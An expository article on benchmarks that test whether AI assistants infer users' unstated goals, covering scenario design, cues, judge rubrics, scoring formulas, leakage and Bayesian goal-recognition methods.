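# Latent-goal benchmarks for proactive assistants: hidden user goals, the cues that point to them, and leakage

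## What these benchmarks test and how they are run

A latent-goal benchmark tests whether an AI assistant can help with something its user wants but never asks for. The benchmark gives an imaginary user an objective, called the *hidden goal* (or latent goal), and a narrower *surface request* to open the conversation with. *Cues* emerge as the user and assistant talk. These are facts that make the hidden goal more likely without naming it. The score depends on whether the assistant acts on the hidden goal, whereas most tests of language models score the answer to a fully stated question or instruction.

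*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Boson AI, gives an example from the end of a conversation. After spending several turns preparing an installation for an event, the user signs off by saying that the packet is final and goes out tonight, and that they will load the hatchback tomorrow after work, in rush hour. One model replies that this sounds like a clean plan and wishes the user a safe drive. Another advises packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord go in last and come out first. Both replies read well, but only the second uses the detail about the hatchback.

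Harfi and colleagues call the second kind of reply proactive and the first reactive. A proactive reply helps with a need that the conversation so far implies but does not state. Much of their definition concerns what does not count as proactive. If the user had asked for packing advice, even excellent advice would be reactive, because the message made the action obvious. Asking whether the user plans to take a car would also be reactive, since the user has just mentioned one. "Let me know if you need anything" does not count as proactive either, because it would fit the end of any conversation.

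The difference between passing and failing can be smaller than in this pair of replies. In a second version of the sign-off, one of the paper's worked examples, Qwen3.5-397B mentions the hatchback, praises the user's plan for the tripod and offers to help with trouble on site, but it fails. GPT-5.5 passes by giving a final checklist (projector and power cable, gaffer tape, a backup copy on USB) and suggesting that the user pack the car that same night. A reply gets no credit for repeating a cue; it has to offer new help based on details from the conversation.

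### The parts of a test and the course of one run

Each test conversation is based on a scenario record, which contains the hidden goal, the surface request, the cues and a list of the help that a good assistant would think of. A language model, the *simulated user*, plays the person, following instructions on what to disclose and when. The *assistant under test* sees only the conversation and is not told that the test is about proactivity. A *judge*, usually another language model, grades replies using a written *rubric* that defines what earns a pass, partial credit or a fail. ProactBench adds a Planner, a model that never sends messages to the assistant. It directs the simulated user, chooses which replies count towards the score and writes the rubric for each of them.

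Before the conversation starts, a language model drafts a scenario around a synthetic profile of a US resident. A second step turns the draft into a plan that sets when each cue should appear, and a model from a different family audits the plan. The conversation then lasts up to ten turns. The Planner gives an instruction such as "mention that the coordinator is away", the simulated user phrases it in an assigned style (terse users write 5 to 25 words a message, chatty ones 40 to 100), and the assistant replies.

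In one dialogue printed by Harfi and colleagues, a chatty user asks what usually goes into a 60% design review package for a small streetscape, and adds that the drainage markups and clash notes are still open because the coordinator is out this week. The surface request is for an outline of the package, and the cue is the coordinator's absence. Before the assistant answers, the Planner fixes a rubric under which that absence means that nobody owns the open items and the schedule may slip. Qwen3.5-397B passes by advising the user to mark the drawings as preliminary, keep a log of known issues and warn the client that the next deadline may need a buffer. GPT-5.5 suggests a coordination log but mostly returns the checklist the user requested, so it earns partial credit. A pass scores 1, partial credit 0.5 and a fail 0, and the judge must support each verdict with a reason and an exact quotation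 from the reply.

Points in the dialogue where the judge grades a reply are *scored turns*; ProactBench calls them triggers, and it calls cues anchors. They come in three types, which follow the course of a conversation:

| Type in ProactBench | Intended turns | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 1–3 | Infer an unstated need from a single cue |
| Critical | 4–7 | Combine two or more cues into a new conclusion |
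| Recovery | 8–10 | Offer something useful and specific after the user has signed off |

The streetscape reply is an emergent turn, and the hatchback reply is a recovery turn. The benchmark has 198 dialogues with 624 scored turns.

These dialogues took place only once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. To test another model, Harfi and colleagues replay a stored dialogue up to a scored turn, have the new model write that one reply, and grade it against the original rubric. Every model gets the same conversation and criteria, and a full test requires only one new reply per scored turn. However, the tested model cannot shape the conversation. A model that would have brought up the packing at turn five has no chance to do so, and at turn eight it must continue a conversation in which Gemini didn't bring it up.

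*π-Bench* (2026), the other benchmark whose construction is closely documented, runs a live conversation between the assistant and a simulated user. Its 100 tasks are divided among five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each with 20 successive work sessions and a shared folder of files. Each task has several hidden intents, such as a constraint, a preference, or a file-naming convention from an earlier session. These are mostly smaller than the goals in ProactBench. The simulated user watches the assistant work and closes each intent under one of three labels. "Completed" means the assistant dealt with it before the user said anything. "Inferred", a slightly misleading label, means the assistant asked a focused question and the user answered. "Provided" means the assistant did neither and the user had to volunteer the requirement.

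The proactivity score is the share of intents under the first two labels:

proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden intents

An assistant that settles two of five intents unprompted, draws out one with a question and leaves two for the user to supply would score 3/5. A separate score, completeness, records how many items on a checklist for the finished work the assistant satisfied. A passive assistant can score low on the first measure and high on completeness, because the user eventually supplies whatever it missed. The simulated user in *π-Bench* also does part of the judging, since it assigns each intent its label.

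In both benchmarks, an assistant can earn credit by asking a question. Under the Planner's instructions in ProactBench, a question passes if it probes an unstated implication of a cue and fails if it asks about something the user has already mentioned. In *π-Bench*, the user replies and the assistant can act on the answer, but in a replayed ProactBench dialogue, the judge grades the question before the tested model can write anything more.

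### Inferable and yet unstated

This setup is designed to meet two requirements. The conversation must not state the hidden goal, or the assistant would only have to follow an instruction. The assistant must also have a fair chance of working out the goal, or success would depend on luck. A goal that meets the second requirement is *recoverable*, meaning that the available evidence or a well-chosen question can distinguish it from other possible goals.

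The demands conflict because every detail that makes the goal easier to infer also brings the text closer to stating it. Small changes to the hatchback message show this. If the user had written "I never know how to pack the car for these things," packing advice would be the obvious reply, and a pass would show little more than reading comprehension. If the user had left out the car and written only that the packet was final, a reply about loading order would be a guess, and the judge would be failing assistants for not making it. The actual message falls somewhere between these versions, and no formula determines where.

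A score alone is therefore hard to interpret. An assistant may fail because it missed the cue or because the cue was too vague to indicate the goal, and it may pass because it inferred well or because the cue gave the goal away. Harfi and colleagues address these two problems with cues at separate stages. Their scenario-generation prompt forbids naming the hidden goal in the surface request or the cues, and a later audit checks that the cues are sufficient to infer it. A good scenario must meet both requirements, since vague cues could satisfy the first and blunt ones the second. They also limit the simulated user to one main cue per message, because disclosing everything at once would reduce the task to searching a document.

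*π-Bench* eases the tension by giving the assistant more evidence. The assistant can draw on earlier sessions and files, and it can ask when these leave the goal unclear, so the benchmark can fairly include more goals. But the formula above gives the same credit for working something out as for asking about it, so the proactivity score alone does not show which of the two an assistant is good at.

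An assistant can also pass without inferring anything if it receives the rubric, the plan or wording from the scenario record. *Leakage* occurs when such information reaches the assistant by any route other than inference from the intended cues or a question that the test allows.

### From the railway clerk to the benchmarks of 2026

Computer scientists were working on unstated goals long before there were language models to test. *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (Allen and Perrault, 1979) sketched how a listener infers a speaker's plan from their words, and *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) developed the account at length. In one of their examples, a customer in a shop asks where the steaks are, and the clerk answers, "How many do you want?" To say that, the clerk must have inferred that the customer wants steaks and then decided to fetch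 them.

Their main example is a traveller at an information booth who asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Allen and Perrault break the clerk's reasoning into small steps:

1. Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who want to know whether something is so often want it to be so. The traveller plausibly wants the clerk to know the time.
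3. Knowing the time is a precondition for telling it, so the traveller plausibly wants the clerk to tell it.
4. The effect of telling is that the traveller knows. That is the goal.

The clerk then looks through this reconstructed plan for obstacles, which are goals the traveller cannot easily reach without help, and removes them by answering, "Yes, at 3:15." Every step is uncertain. Someone who wants to know whether something is true may hope that it is or that it isn't, so Allen and Perrault already had to deal with rival goals, and they use rules of thumb to rank the competing readings. One rule lowers the rank of any reading in which the speaker is trying to bring about something they already believe is true.

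They also drew a distinction that helps classify these benchmarks. The traveller may have meant the clerk to infer the real request behind the question, in which case the question was an indirect request, and a clerk who cannot give the time owes an explanation. Or the traveller wanted only a yes or no, and the clerk said more to be helpful. ProactBench fits the second case, because its cues are background details and a user who mentions a hatchback is not hinting at anything. An assistant that responds to such a cue offers help the user did not expect, which makes the help valuable but also risks annoying the user.

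Perrault and Allen report a working program that simulated a railway station clerk, taking in simple English sentences and producing the speech acts it recognised. They chose this setting because exchanges there are short and travellers have a limited set of goals. A benchmark built on people's jobs, hobbies and travel has no such limit. Researchers still study the older form of the problem. *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, from November 2026, tested whether language models could name a person's goals when given the person's plan and a robot's goals. In a second experiment, the models could first question another model that had the answer.

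Work on language-model assistants approached hidden goals through vague instructions. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced IN3 ("Intention-in-Interaction"), a benchmark of tasks such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city". This instruction omits the city's name and doesn't define "best". GPT-4 proposed the missing details for each task, human annotators corrected them, and each detail got one of three levels of importance. The city ranks above the criteria for "best" because no search is possible without it. In the test conversations, the assistant had to judge whether the task was vague, ask for what was missing and sum up what the user wanted. People at roughly undergraduate level played the users.

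In IN3, the user states a goal but leaves out a detail. The yoga student asks for a yoga class, and nothing in the message indicates the city, so the assistant should ask. Only 13 of the 108 tasks are already clear, which makes asking a mistake. A model that called every task vague would therefore be right 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the best model that Qian and colleagues tested, which they had trained for this purpose. The 85% score is thus weak evidence that a model can recognize when not to ask. Their small pilot on ten tasks is more informative. Llama 2 asked about 23 details, only 7 of which the annotators had listed, while Mistral asked about 8, of which they had listed 7. Qian and colleagues also remarked that language models could replace the users entirely, and most of the later benchmarks took this approach.

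*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProactiveBench, an early benchmark for proactive agents whose name is easily confused with ProactBench. The user doesn't have to say anything to the assistant. The assistant watches events on a computer, such as an email from John proposing a meeting, and either offers to do something or stays silent. The assistant scores when it makes an offer the user would accept, or when it stays silent and the user needed no help. By October 2026, the reference list of *HALO* (2026), another such benchmark, included at least eight tests of proactive agents.

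The benchmarks differ mostly in where the evidence of a user's goal comes from. *Act2Intention* (2026) uses people's on-screen actions and covers 72,511 intentions across 52 apps. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) has 200 scenarios built as chains of needs, with annotations marking when a need becomes predictable from earlier ones. In *Hear2Act* (2026), the cue can be how the user speaks. A user who would rather travel by day may say so, or may only say "That could work..." with a hesitation that the assistant has to notice.

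*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (November 2026) returns to IN3's approach but replaces the students with a simulated user. This user reveals a piece of hidden information only when a question touches on it. Its evasive answers contain no cues either, so even an assistant that is good at picking up cues would learn little without asking good questions.

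## The hidden goal and how it is written down

Harfi and colleagues use a scenario about a store worker to show how a hidden goal differs from a surface request. The worker asks an assistant to turn eight weeks of figures on cash variance (the gap between the money in the till and the sales it recorded), voided sales and waste into a clean one-page summary. The worker also has a 15-minute meeting with the store manager next Wednesday after closing, and wants to use it to ask for more responsibility on shifts. For that they need a short, evidence-backed review of their own work and an order in which to raise the points. Even a perfect summary of the figures would not give the worker a case to put to the manager, although it would satisfy the request.

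ProactBench defines a hidden goal as an objective that the user wants to reach but does not disclose. The definition leaves implicit that the goal must require something beyond the surface request. If carrying out that request perfectly would give the user everything they wanted, the scenario has no hidden goal, though it may still have hidden details.

### Goals, details, preferences and rules

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark in which assistants shop and book travel for simulated users, separates goals from preferences formally. A user has one goal, such as buying a pair of running shoes, and *n* preferences, such as a price under $80 and the colour white. The score for a purchase is

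score = [goal met] × (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

where [goal met] is 1 or 0, and each r, between 0 and 1, measures how well the purchase satisfies one preference. With these two preferences, white running shoes at $95 would score 0.5 and white sandals at $60 would score nothing. Users in *ACCORD* open with their goal and hold back preferences, which is the reverse of ProactBench.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* separates requests whose purpose is unclear ("help me work on this text" could mean translating or summarising it) from requests whose purpose is clear but which lack a detail, such as a request for a laptop recommendation that gives no budget. Its benchmark uses real questions to a commercial assistant, which contain on average 1.36 purposes and 4.63 details each. The benchmark hides the purpose by weakening or removing the words that express it. For example, a request to summarise an article in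 five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications, becomes a request to "work on" the article but keeps the bullet points and the economic focus.

Any reader can see the gap in the altered request. The two tests are quite different because the store worker's request for a one-page summary has no such gap, so an assistant that is good at noticing vagueness would find nothing to ask about.

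Some benchmarks record the user's goal separately from the details of the task. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, the simulated user has one goal and a list of hidden information, such as what time a family dinner should start. Its 199 multi-turn validation tasks contain 268 of these hidden items, with a median of one per task. The simulated user answers questions about the items, but none of them changes the user's goal.

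The table below applies these terms and three related ones to the store worker. The first example comes from the scenario, and the others are invented.

| Term | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Why the user wants the work done | Making a case to the manager for more responsibility |
| Missing detail | A value the assistant needs to do the work | Which of two registers the figures cover |
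| Preference | Which of several acceptable results the user likes best | A chart instead of a table |
| Constraint | Which results are unacceptable | No customer names in the summary |
| Standing rule | How to handle later tasks as well as this one | Never send anything to the manager without asking |
| Later step | What follows once the request is complete | Adding next week's figures |

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for standing rules. It tests whether an assistant asks about a stable preference that the current task does not need but a later task will need.

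Later steps are harder to distinguish from goals because ProactBench scores both. On a recovery turn, an assistant can pass by offering a packing list without working out why the user wanted the earlier help. Recovery turns make up 191 of the 624 scored turns, so nearly a third of the benchmark doesn't strictly require inferring a hidden goal.

One goal can also serve another. The store worker wants a summary to help make a case for more responsibility, and perhaps wants more responsibility in order to earn more. Harfi and colleagues' record stops at preparing the case, which seems sensible because an assistant can help with that in a chat but cannot grant a promotion. The choice still affects what counts as help. If the recorded goal had been better pay, a good assistant might have suggested looking at openings in other stores. Under the goal as written, a judge would have little reason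 to credit that suggestion.

### The six fields of a ProactBench record

A ProactBench record has six fields, and Harfi and colleagues print four of them for the store worker. The `hidden_main_goal` field holds the objective, which the rest of the record has to match. Without this objective, a language model drafting a scenario could produce three interesting facts and four useful suggestions that were unrelated. The judge never sees this field, and it affects the score only through the plan and the rubrics.

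The surface request goes in `explicit_trigger` and has to be a closed task, one that a competent assistant can finish as asked. If the worker had opened with "help me with my numbers", any sensible assistant would have asked what the numbers were for, and the user would have had to reveal the goal or dodge the question. A closed request also lets a reactive assistant stop at a complete and respectable answer. Without such an answer, the test could not distinguish an assistant that looked further from one that was only trying to understand the request.

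`implicit_anchors` lists two or three cues. The store worker's are:

- The manager has added a 15-minute one-on-one after closing next Wednesday.
- The worker keeps weekly notes on register fixes, training help and waste counts.
- Recent records show almost no cash variance, and several shifts on which the worker handled register problems without calling a manager.

Harfi and colleagues describe each cue as neutral by itself and say that together the cues point to the goal, although they may not rule out other goals. If the record had no cues, the Planner would have to invent evidence during the conversation, and nobody could check beforehand whether it was sufficient.

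The `proactive_subtasks` field breaks the goal into two to four actions that a fully proactive assistant would think of, because a goal such as "support for a request for more responsibility" is too general for a reply to achieve directly. The Planner uses these actions to write the rubrics. For the store worker, plausible entries would be choosing the strongest incidents from the weekly notes and drafting an opening line for the meeting. Without these entries, the Planner would have to define good help during the conversation, and its definition might vary between dialogues.

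`ideal_assistant_trajectory` describes a minimal passing conversation, with one reactive step, one inference, one synthesis of several facts and one recovery step. A scenario can have a good goal and good cues but still give the assistant nothing to combine halfway through, or nothing to suggest after the user signs off. Writing out the trajectory exposes these gaps before anyone builds a dialogue on the scenario.

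Finally, `persona_alignment_check` is a single sentence stating that no subtask breaks the user's hard limits on money, professional role or ethics. For the store worker, it states that the help relies on the worker's own records, keeps to normal communication between employee and manager, and requires no improper access or extra spending. Without this check, the rubric might reward an assistant for telling the worker to pull colleagues' till records for comparison, which would strengthen the worker's case but could get the worker fired. The sentence is weak evidence by itself because the model that writes it also invents the subtasks, but the later audit of the plan checks again that they respect the limits.

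ProactBench has no field for what the user does not know. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which evaluates simulated users, gives each one a private blueprint with a persona, a goal, task-specific instructions, and separate entries for what the user knows and does not know. Suppose the assistant asks the store worker whether anyone else wants the extra shifts. In ProactBench, the Planner and the simulated user have a detailed persona to draw on, but no field records that the worker doesn't know. They may invent an answer, and an invented rival for the shifts would be an unplanned cue.

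All 198 ProactBench dialogues come from 25 scenario records. A language model drafted 500 candidates for 50 synthetic people. Harfi and colleagues kept five in each of five areas of life (work, sport, arts, travel and food). They rejected candidates that, for example, resembled scenarios already kept or relied on live information the assistant could not get. They then planned each scenario in ten communication styles. The audit and later errors eliminated 52 of the resulting 250 plans. The benchmark's users therefore vary much more in how they talk than in what they want.

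### Lists of hidden intents

*π-Bench* scores separate hidden intents rather than one overall goal, and its 100 tasks contain 524 of them. The pharmacist's 20 tasks have 195, almost ten each, while tasks for the other four users average about four. Missing one therefore lowers the proactivity score by about a tenth on a typical pharmacist task and about a quarter on the others. The score also depends on how finely an annotator divides a requirement. For example, a meal-planning task lists the protein, fat and carbohydrates in each meal as one intent and the daily totals as another. Merging the two would change the assistant's score even if it behaved the same way.

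Annotators follow written rules for the opening request. It should be short and suit the user's role, with no phrasing that sounds like a benchmark. It must state a task clearly enough for the assistant to start useful work, and it must not mention files or actions that do not exist in the test environment. It must also leave out at least one important requirement, whereas ProactBench requires the opening request to be complete on its own terms.

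A second set of rules covers the hidden intents:

- The opening request must not already contain the intent.
- The intent must affect how the assistant does the task, the quality of the result or a later decision, which excludes arbitrary preferences.
- Its wording must be specific enough for the simulated user to decide whether the assistant has dealt with it. "Make it better" is too vague.
- Where relevant, annotators mark whether it applies to one session or carries over to others. An intent that carries over needs supporting evidence in earlier sessions or files.

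These are good rules, but at least one published example appears to break the first. A pharmacist asks the assistant to read a booking brief for a laboratory instrument and send a message through a simulated Gmail account, rather than stopping at a draft. One hidden intent is to send the email directly instead of relying only on a draft, which the user has already asked for, going by the paper's summary of the request. Two more intents concern details from the brief that the user told the assistant to read, so including them takes care but hardly any inference about what the user wants.

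*π-Bench* prints a sample task to show its file format. In it, a researcher says that a local file lists recently accepted papers and asks the assistant to organise several that relate to "my research theme". The hidden intents specify the theme and the approximate number of papers. For each paper, they also call for a short introduction with the main technical points, the official link where available, a link to the code or a statement that none is public, and a judgement on whether and how the user should follow up the work.

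"Include the official link" is not a goal under the definition above, since nobody asks for a reading list in order to obtain links. It may be a preference, and there is some support for treating it as this user's own. In a case study of what looks like the same task, earlier sessions had established that the researcher wanted a small batch of papers with links, information on open-source code and concrete ways to follow up. An assistant that remembered this could include links based on evidence about the user.

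However, a careful assistant would include links for almost anyone, so it could satisfy this item without remembering any earlier session. It would need those sessions to name the research theme. To tell the two kinds of item apart, it helps to imagine a different user making the same request. The theme would probably change, but the need for links would not. Items that stay the same for every user mostly measure thoroughness, and the proactivity score counts them equally with the rest.

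The researcher does have a goal in the fuller sense. According to the task description, they are starting a small research project and will need to choose a topic. The hidden intents don't include this. The closest is the one about which papers are worth following, and an assistant could satisfy the others without realising that the user had a topic to choose.

The meal-planning task shows that an assistant can recognise a user's goal without anticipating all their hidden intents. The user asks for a week of meals at 20 to 30 yuan each, and an earlier session on choosing equipment revealed that they were trying to gain muscle. Claude Opus 4.6 mentions the muscle-gain programme in its first reply and favours high-protein meals, so it has connected the request to the goal. The user still has to ask for nutrient amounts per meal, daily totals and a fallback for each meal, all of which are hidden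 intents. DeepSeek V3.2 does not mention muscle gain in its first reply, but it gets credit for choosing food that is easy to buy on or near campus.

In other tasks, the hidden intents are only missing details. In one, a marketer's assistant receives an automated notice to write a client's final apology letter. The letter's purpose is obvious, and the three hidden intents are the scale of the outage, its official cause and the approved compensation. GPT-5.4 correctly asked for these facts instead of making them up.

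A model's proactivity score on *π-Bench* mainly measures how well it anticipates requirements, not how often it discovers hidden goals. The intents are still reasonable to measure, since someone who delegates a lot of work may care more about getting the fallback meals than about having their motives understood.

### Several goals, changing goals and new preferences

A record with a single goal field works badly for a user who wants two things. Suppose the store worker also hopes to stop working closing shifts. An assistant that suggested bringing up the schedule at the meeting would be right about the user, but no subtask would cover the suggestion, so it would probably get no credit. The two goals might also conflict if the extra responsibility came with more late nights. The record would then need to include both goals and rank them by importance.

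Other formats offer parts of a solution. The annotations in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* link every detail to the purpose it serves, so a request with two purposes keeps their details separate. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users of customer services, groups actions into tasks that each correspond to a single order or transaction. Its records keep these tasks separate from rules about how the user speaks and what the user shares. For the store worker, the same approach would tie each cue and subtask to either the promotion or the schedule.

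Goals can also change during a conversation. ProactBench's plans allow for assistants that are more or less proactive, but the record has one main goal for all ten turns. If the manager cancelled the meeting at turn six, the subtasks about speaking order would become useless. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a paper on controlling what simulated users do next, usefully distinguishes between users who "initiate" a new top-level goal and users who "amend" an existing task. A worker who decides to put the same case in an email is amending the task. One who gives up on the manager and applies to another store has a new goal, even though much of the same evidence would serve both goals.

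To score an assistant fairly when a user's goal changes, the record would have to show when the change happens and which cues reveal it. Otherwise a judge could penalise the assistant for dropping a goal that the user had already abandoned. *ARGUS* records changes that the scenario writer can foresee. It lists "conditional behaviors", such as what a customer will do if a first choice is impossible, separately from the main objectives and includes the condition that triggers them.

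*ACCORD* leaves the goal fixed and varies the preferences instead. It distinguishes four "preference dynamics", which differ in what the user wants and in when the simulated user discloses it. One of its sample records is for a shopper with lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity who wants a protein powder:

| Dynamic | Example in the record | When the simulated user discloses it |
|---|---|---|
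| Hard underspecification | The powder must be dairy-free | When the assistant asks directly |
| Soft underspecification | It should be non-GMO, but satisfaction is still 4 out of 10 if it isn't | The flexibility emerges once the assistant reports difficulty |
| Unachievable preference | Strawberry flavour, with vanilla as a fallback | The fallback emerges once the assistant reports that strawberry is unavailable |
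| Triggered preference | A pack of 19 servings | Only when the assistant mentions that size |

The first two fit the earlier distinctions, the first as a hidden constraint and the second as a hidden preference. With an unachievable preference, the user makes a small change of mind that is scripted in advance. The assistant gets full credit for the fallback, but it has to discover that the first choice is impossible and tell the user.

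*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as preferences that the user does not have until the assistant shows them something. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates sees a shoe with one and realises that they want it. A triggered preference cannot be a hidden goal at the start of the conversation, because nobody can infer an objective that does not exist yet. The assistant can only show the user informative options, which is useful but is a different skill from inferring a hidden goal.

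In the record, however, the preference exists from the beginning, with an instruction to withhold it. In the travel example, the traveller does not want to fly with United, Alaska or American, but will reveal this only if the assistant brings it up. Real travellers who refuse to use certain airlines know this before they start booking. The preference is therefore a hidden constraint, and its disclosure rule is awkward because the simulated user deflects general questions about triggered preferences.

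The results need to be read with that rule in mind. On the shopping tasks, the five models that *ACCORD* tested scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on hard underspecification. The paper calls triggered preferences the hardest kind in both domains, but its travel results are mixed. With standard prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on triggered preferences (0.65) than on unachievable ones (0.61), and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a wider gap in the same direction.

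Some of the lost points may also come from errors by the simulated user. In tests, the model playing the user revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the shopping cases where it should have, and in 75% of the travel cases. The size of the search probably matters too. A travel assistant chooses from about 14 options per booking and may well mention the right feature along the way. A shopping assistant has 1.2 million products to search, and a user who wants 19 servings, for example, won't say so until the assistant happens to name that size.

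## When a hidden goal can be recovered from the conversation

The store worker's three cues fit a plan to ask for more responsibility, but they also fit other explanations. The manager, not the worker, scheduled the meeting, and managers also hold private meetings after closing to discuss complaints. A worker facing a complaint would have good reason to bring tidy figures. The summary may also be a routine report. We can tell whether the hidden goal is recoverable only by comparing it with these alternatives.

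### Comparing the goal with its rivals

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with working out sequences of actions, call this problem goal recognition. They start from a pool of goals a person might have and use the person's behaviour to work out which one it is. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) sets out the comparison using Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

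Here G is a possible goal and O is the evidence the observer has seen. The prior, P(G), is the probability of the goal before any evidence. The likelihood, P(O | G), is the probability of seeing this evidence if the person has that goal. Dividing by P(O) makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

*MindZero* (2026), a method for inferring what users believe and want as they act, starts from the same rule. Applying it exactly can be intractable in realistic settings, where the possible goals are endless, so the method trains a model to propose goals and their probabilities directly.

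With only three goals, the calculation for the store worker is short. The numbers below are purely illustrative, with no data behind them.

| | Ask for responsibility | Answer a complaint | Routine report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood of the meeting | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the weekly notes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the clean record | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

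Assume that, for a given goal, the cues are independent of each other. Each new cue then multiplies a goal's probability by the matching likelihood, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The meeting gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.07, which rescale to 0.24, 0.48 and 0.28. The other cues work the same way:

| Evidence so far | Ask for responsibility | Answer a complaint | Routine report |
|---|---|---|---|
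| Surface request only | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| + meeting | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| + weekly notes | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| + clean record | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The intended goal becomes the most likely one only after the third cue. An assistant that offered to help answer a complaint before then would be wrong, even though that was the best guess available.

The cues also count against different alternatives to the intended goal. The meeting is six times as likely if the worker wants more responsibility as it is if the report is routine, but it doesn't help distinguish that goal from a complaint. The clean record does, because it is eight times as likely under the intended goal as under a complaint. The notes barely help with either alternative.

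The result depends on which rival goals are considered. Asking for a pay rise would fit all three cues as well as asking for responsibility does. If it had a prior of 0.10, taken from the routine report's share, the two requests would end with equal probabilities of 0.40. However, a short review of the worker's achievements would help with either request, so an assistant could offer one without knowing which request the worker wants to make. A benchmark goal needs to be distinguishable only from rivals that call for different help.

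The priors matter as well. If the intended goal had a prior of 0.03 instead of 0.10, and the routine report's prior were 0.07 higher, the routine report would still be more probable after all three cues, at 0.44 to 0.34. Scenario writers can easily miss this because they start from the goal and then look for facts that fit it.

An assistant's task is easier if it knows something is missing. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, one prompt includes the hint that the stated goals are only a subset of what the person wants. A similar hint about the store worker would rule out the routine report and leave the intended goal at 0.83, but assistants in ProactBench don't get one.

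### Sufficient cues and necessary cues

A set of cues is sufficient if it puts the goal clearly ahead of its rivals. A cue is necessary if the others are not sufficient without it. Removing one cue at a time from the calculation above gives:

| Cue removed | Leading goal | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask for responsibility | 0.65 |
| Weekly notes | Ask for responsibility | 0.55 |
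| Clean record | Answer a complaint | 0.30 |
| Meeting | Routine report | 0.30 |

The intended goal leads only when both the meeting and the clean record are counted as evidence, but it would still lead without the notes. This is reassuring because the notes and the record are probably not independent. Both reflect how the worker handles register problems, so the calculation may count some of the same evidence twice.

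The "logical-necessity path" in Harfi and colleagues' audit checks only whether the cues are sufficient, not whether they are necessary. They report that 210 of the 250 plans passed the audit, 40 needed refinement and none failed outright. Each verdict also reflects the audit's other checks, so these totals do not show how often the cues were too weak.

The auditor has to know the hidden goal to make this judgement, and cues tend to look more convincing to someone who already knows the answer. The published description of the check includes no comparison with other possible goals, so a plan could pass because its cues fit the hidden goal well, even if they fit a complaint equally well. A plan could also pass if the surface request alone revealed the goal, making the cues unnecessary.

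An auditor that didn't know the answer would provide better evidence. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a method that could be adapted for this. A language model reads the transcript and compares possible goals in pairs, and the method counts each goal's wins and losses. It then estimates the goal's strength with a beta distribution, whose average is

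(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

A goal that won eight of nine comparisons would score 0.82, and one that won its only comparison would score 0.67 with much more uncertainty. The method accepts a goal when its average is high enough and its variance low enough. A benchmark designer could test whether the recorded goal, left unmarked, wins against several plausible alternatives, though poorly chosen alternatives would weaken the test.

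*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes another kind of necessity, using the "but-for" test of causality. Treating a goal as the cause of someone's actions should require evidence that the actions would not have happened without it. The store worker keeps notes every week and would probably do so with no promotion in mind, which is another reason to treat the notes as weak evidence of that goal, even though they would be useful in the meeting.

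### How soon the goal becomes clear

Scoring a turn is fair only if the goal can be recovered from the conversation by the time the assistant replies. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) studied a similar problem about physical movement. They measured how long someone could act in an environment before their goal became clear, and looked for ways to change the environment so that it became clear sooner.

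In their example, passengers enter an airport hall and walk to one of two gates, for domestic or international flights. A passenger can take four steps straight ahead on a shortest route to either gate, and only the turn to the left or right reveals which one. The "worst-case distinctiveness" of the hall is therefore 4. In general, it is

wcd = the length of the longest path that begins an optimal route to at least two goals

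Once an optimal passenger has taken more steps than this measure, at most one goal still fits their path. A barrier in front of the entrance makes passengers turn immediately, which reduces the measure to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

One way to calculate the measure is to plan routes for two passengers with different gates, counting each step they take together as slightly less than a full step. The joint plan with the lowest total keeps them together for as long as possible without a detour, because the reduction is too small to make up for extra steps. The number of steps before they separate is the worst-case distinctiveness for that pair of goals.

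For a conversation, the equivalent is the number of cues a user can disclose before the intended goal becomes the most likely one. In the store worker's case, that number is two in the order given above. If the clean record came straight after the meeting, the intended goal would be the most likely after the second cue. A designer who wants to score that inference at turn five should therefore disclose the meeting and the clean record first, and could leave out the notes.

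No single cue makes the intended goal more likely than the alternatives, so an assistant can't fairly be expected to infer it on an emergent turn, when only one cue is available. ProactBench avoids this problem because its Planner bases each rubric on the cues disclosed so far. In the streetscape example, the assistant only has to recognize what the coordinator's absence implies. However, the logical-necessity check covers the main goal, so it does not establish whether these smaller inferences are recoverable.

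The comparison with conversations has limits because the original model assumes that people take optimal routes, that each action has only one possible outcome and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) relaxes the first and third assumptions. If passengers can waste up to two steps, the worst case rises to 6 and the single barrier no longer helps, although three barriers bring it back to 0. If parts of the hall have no sensors, a passenger's goal can stay hidden even after they turn towards a gate. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the measure to other kinds of suboptimal behaviour.

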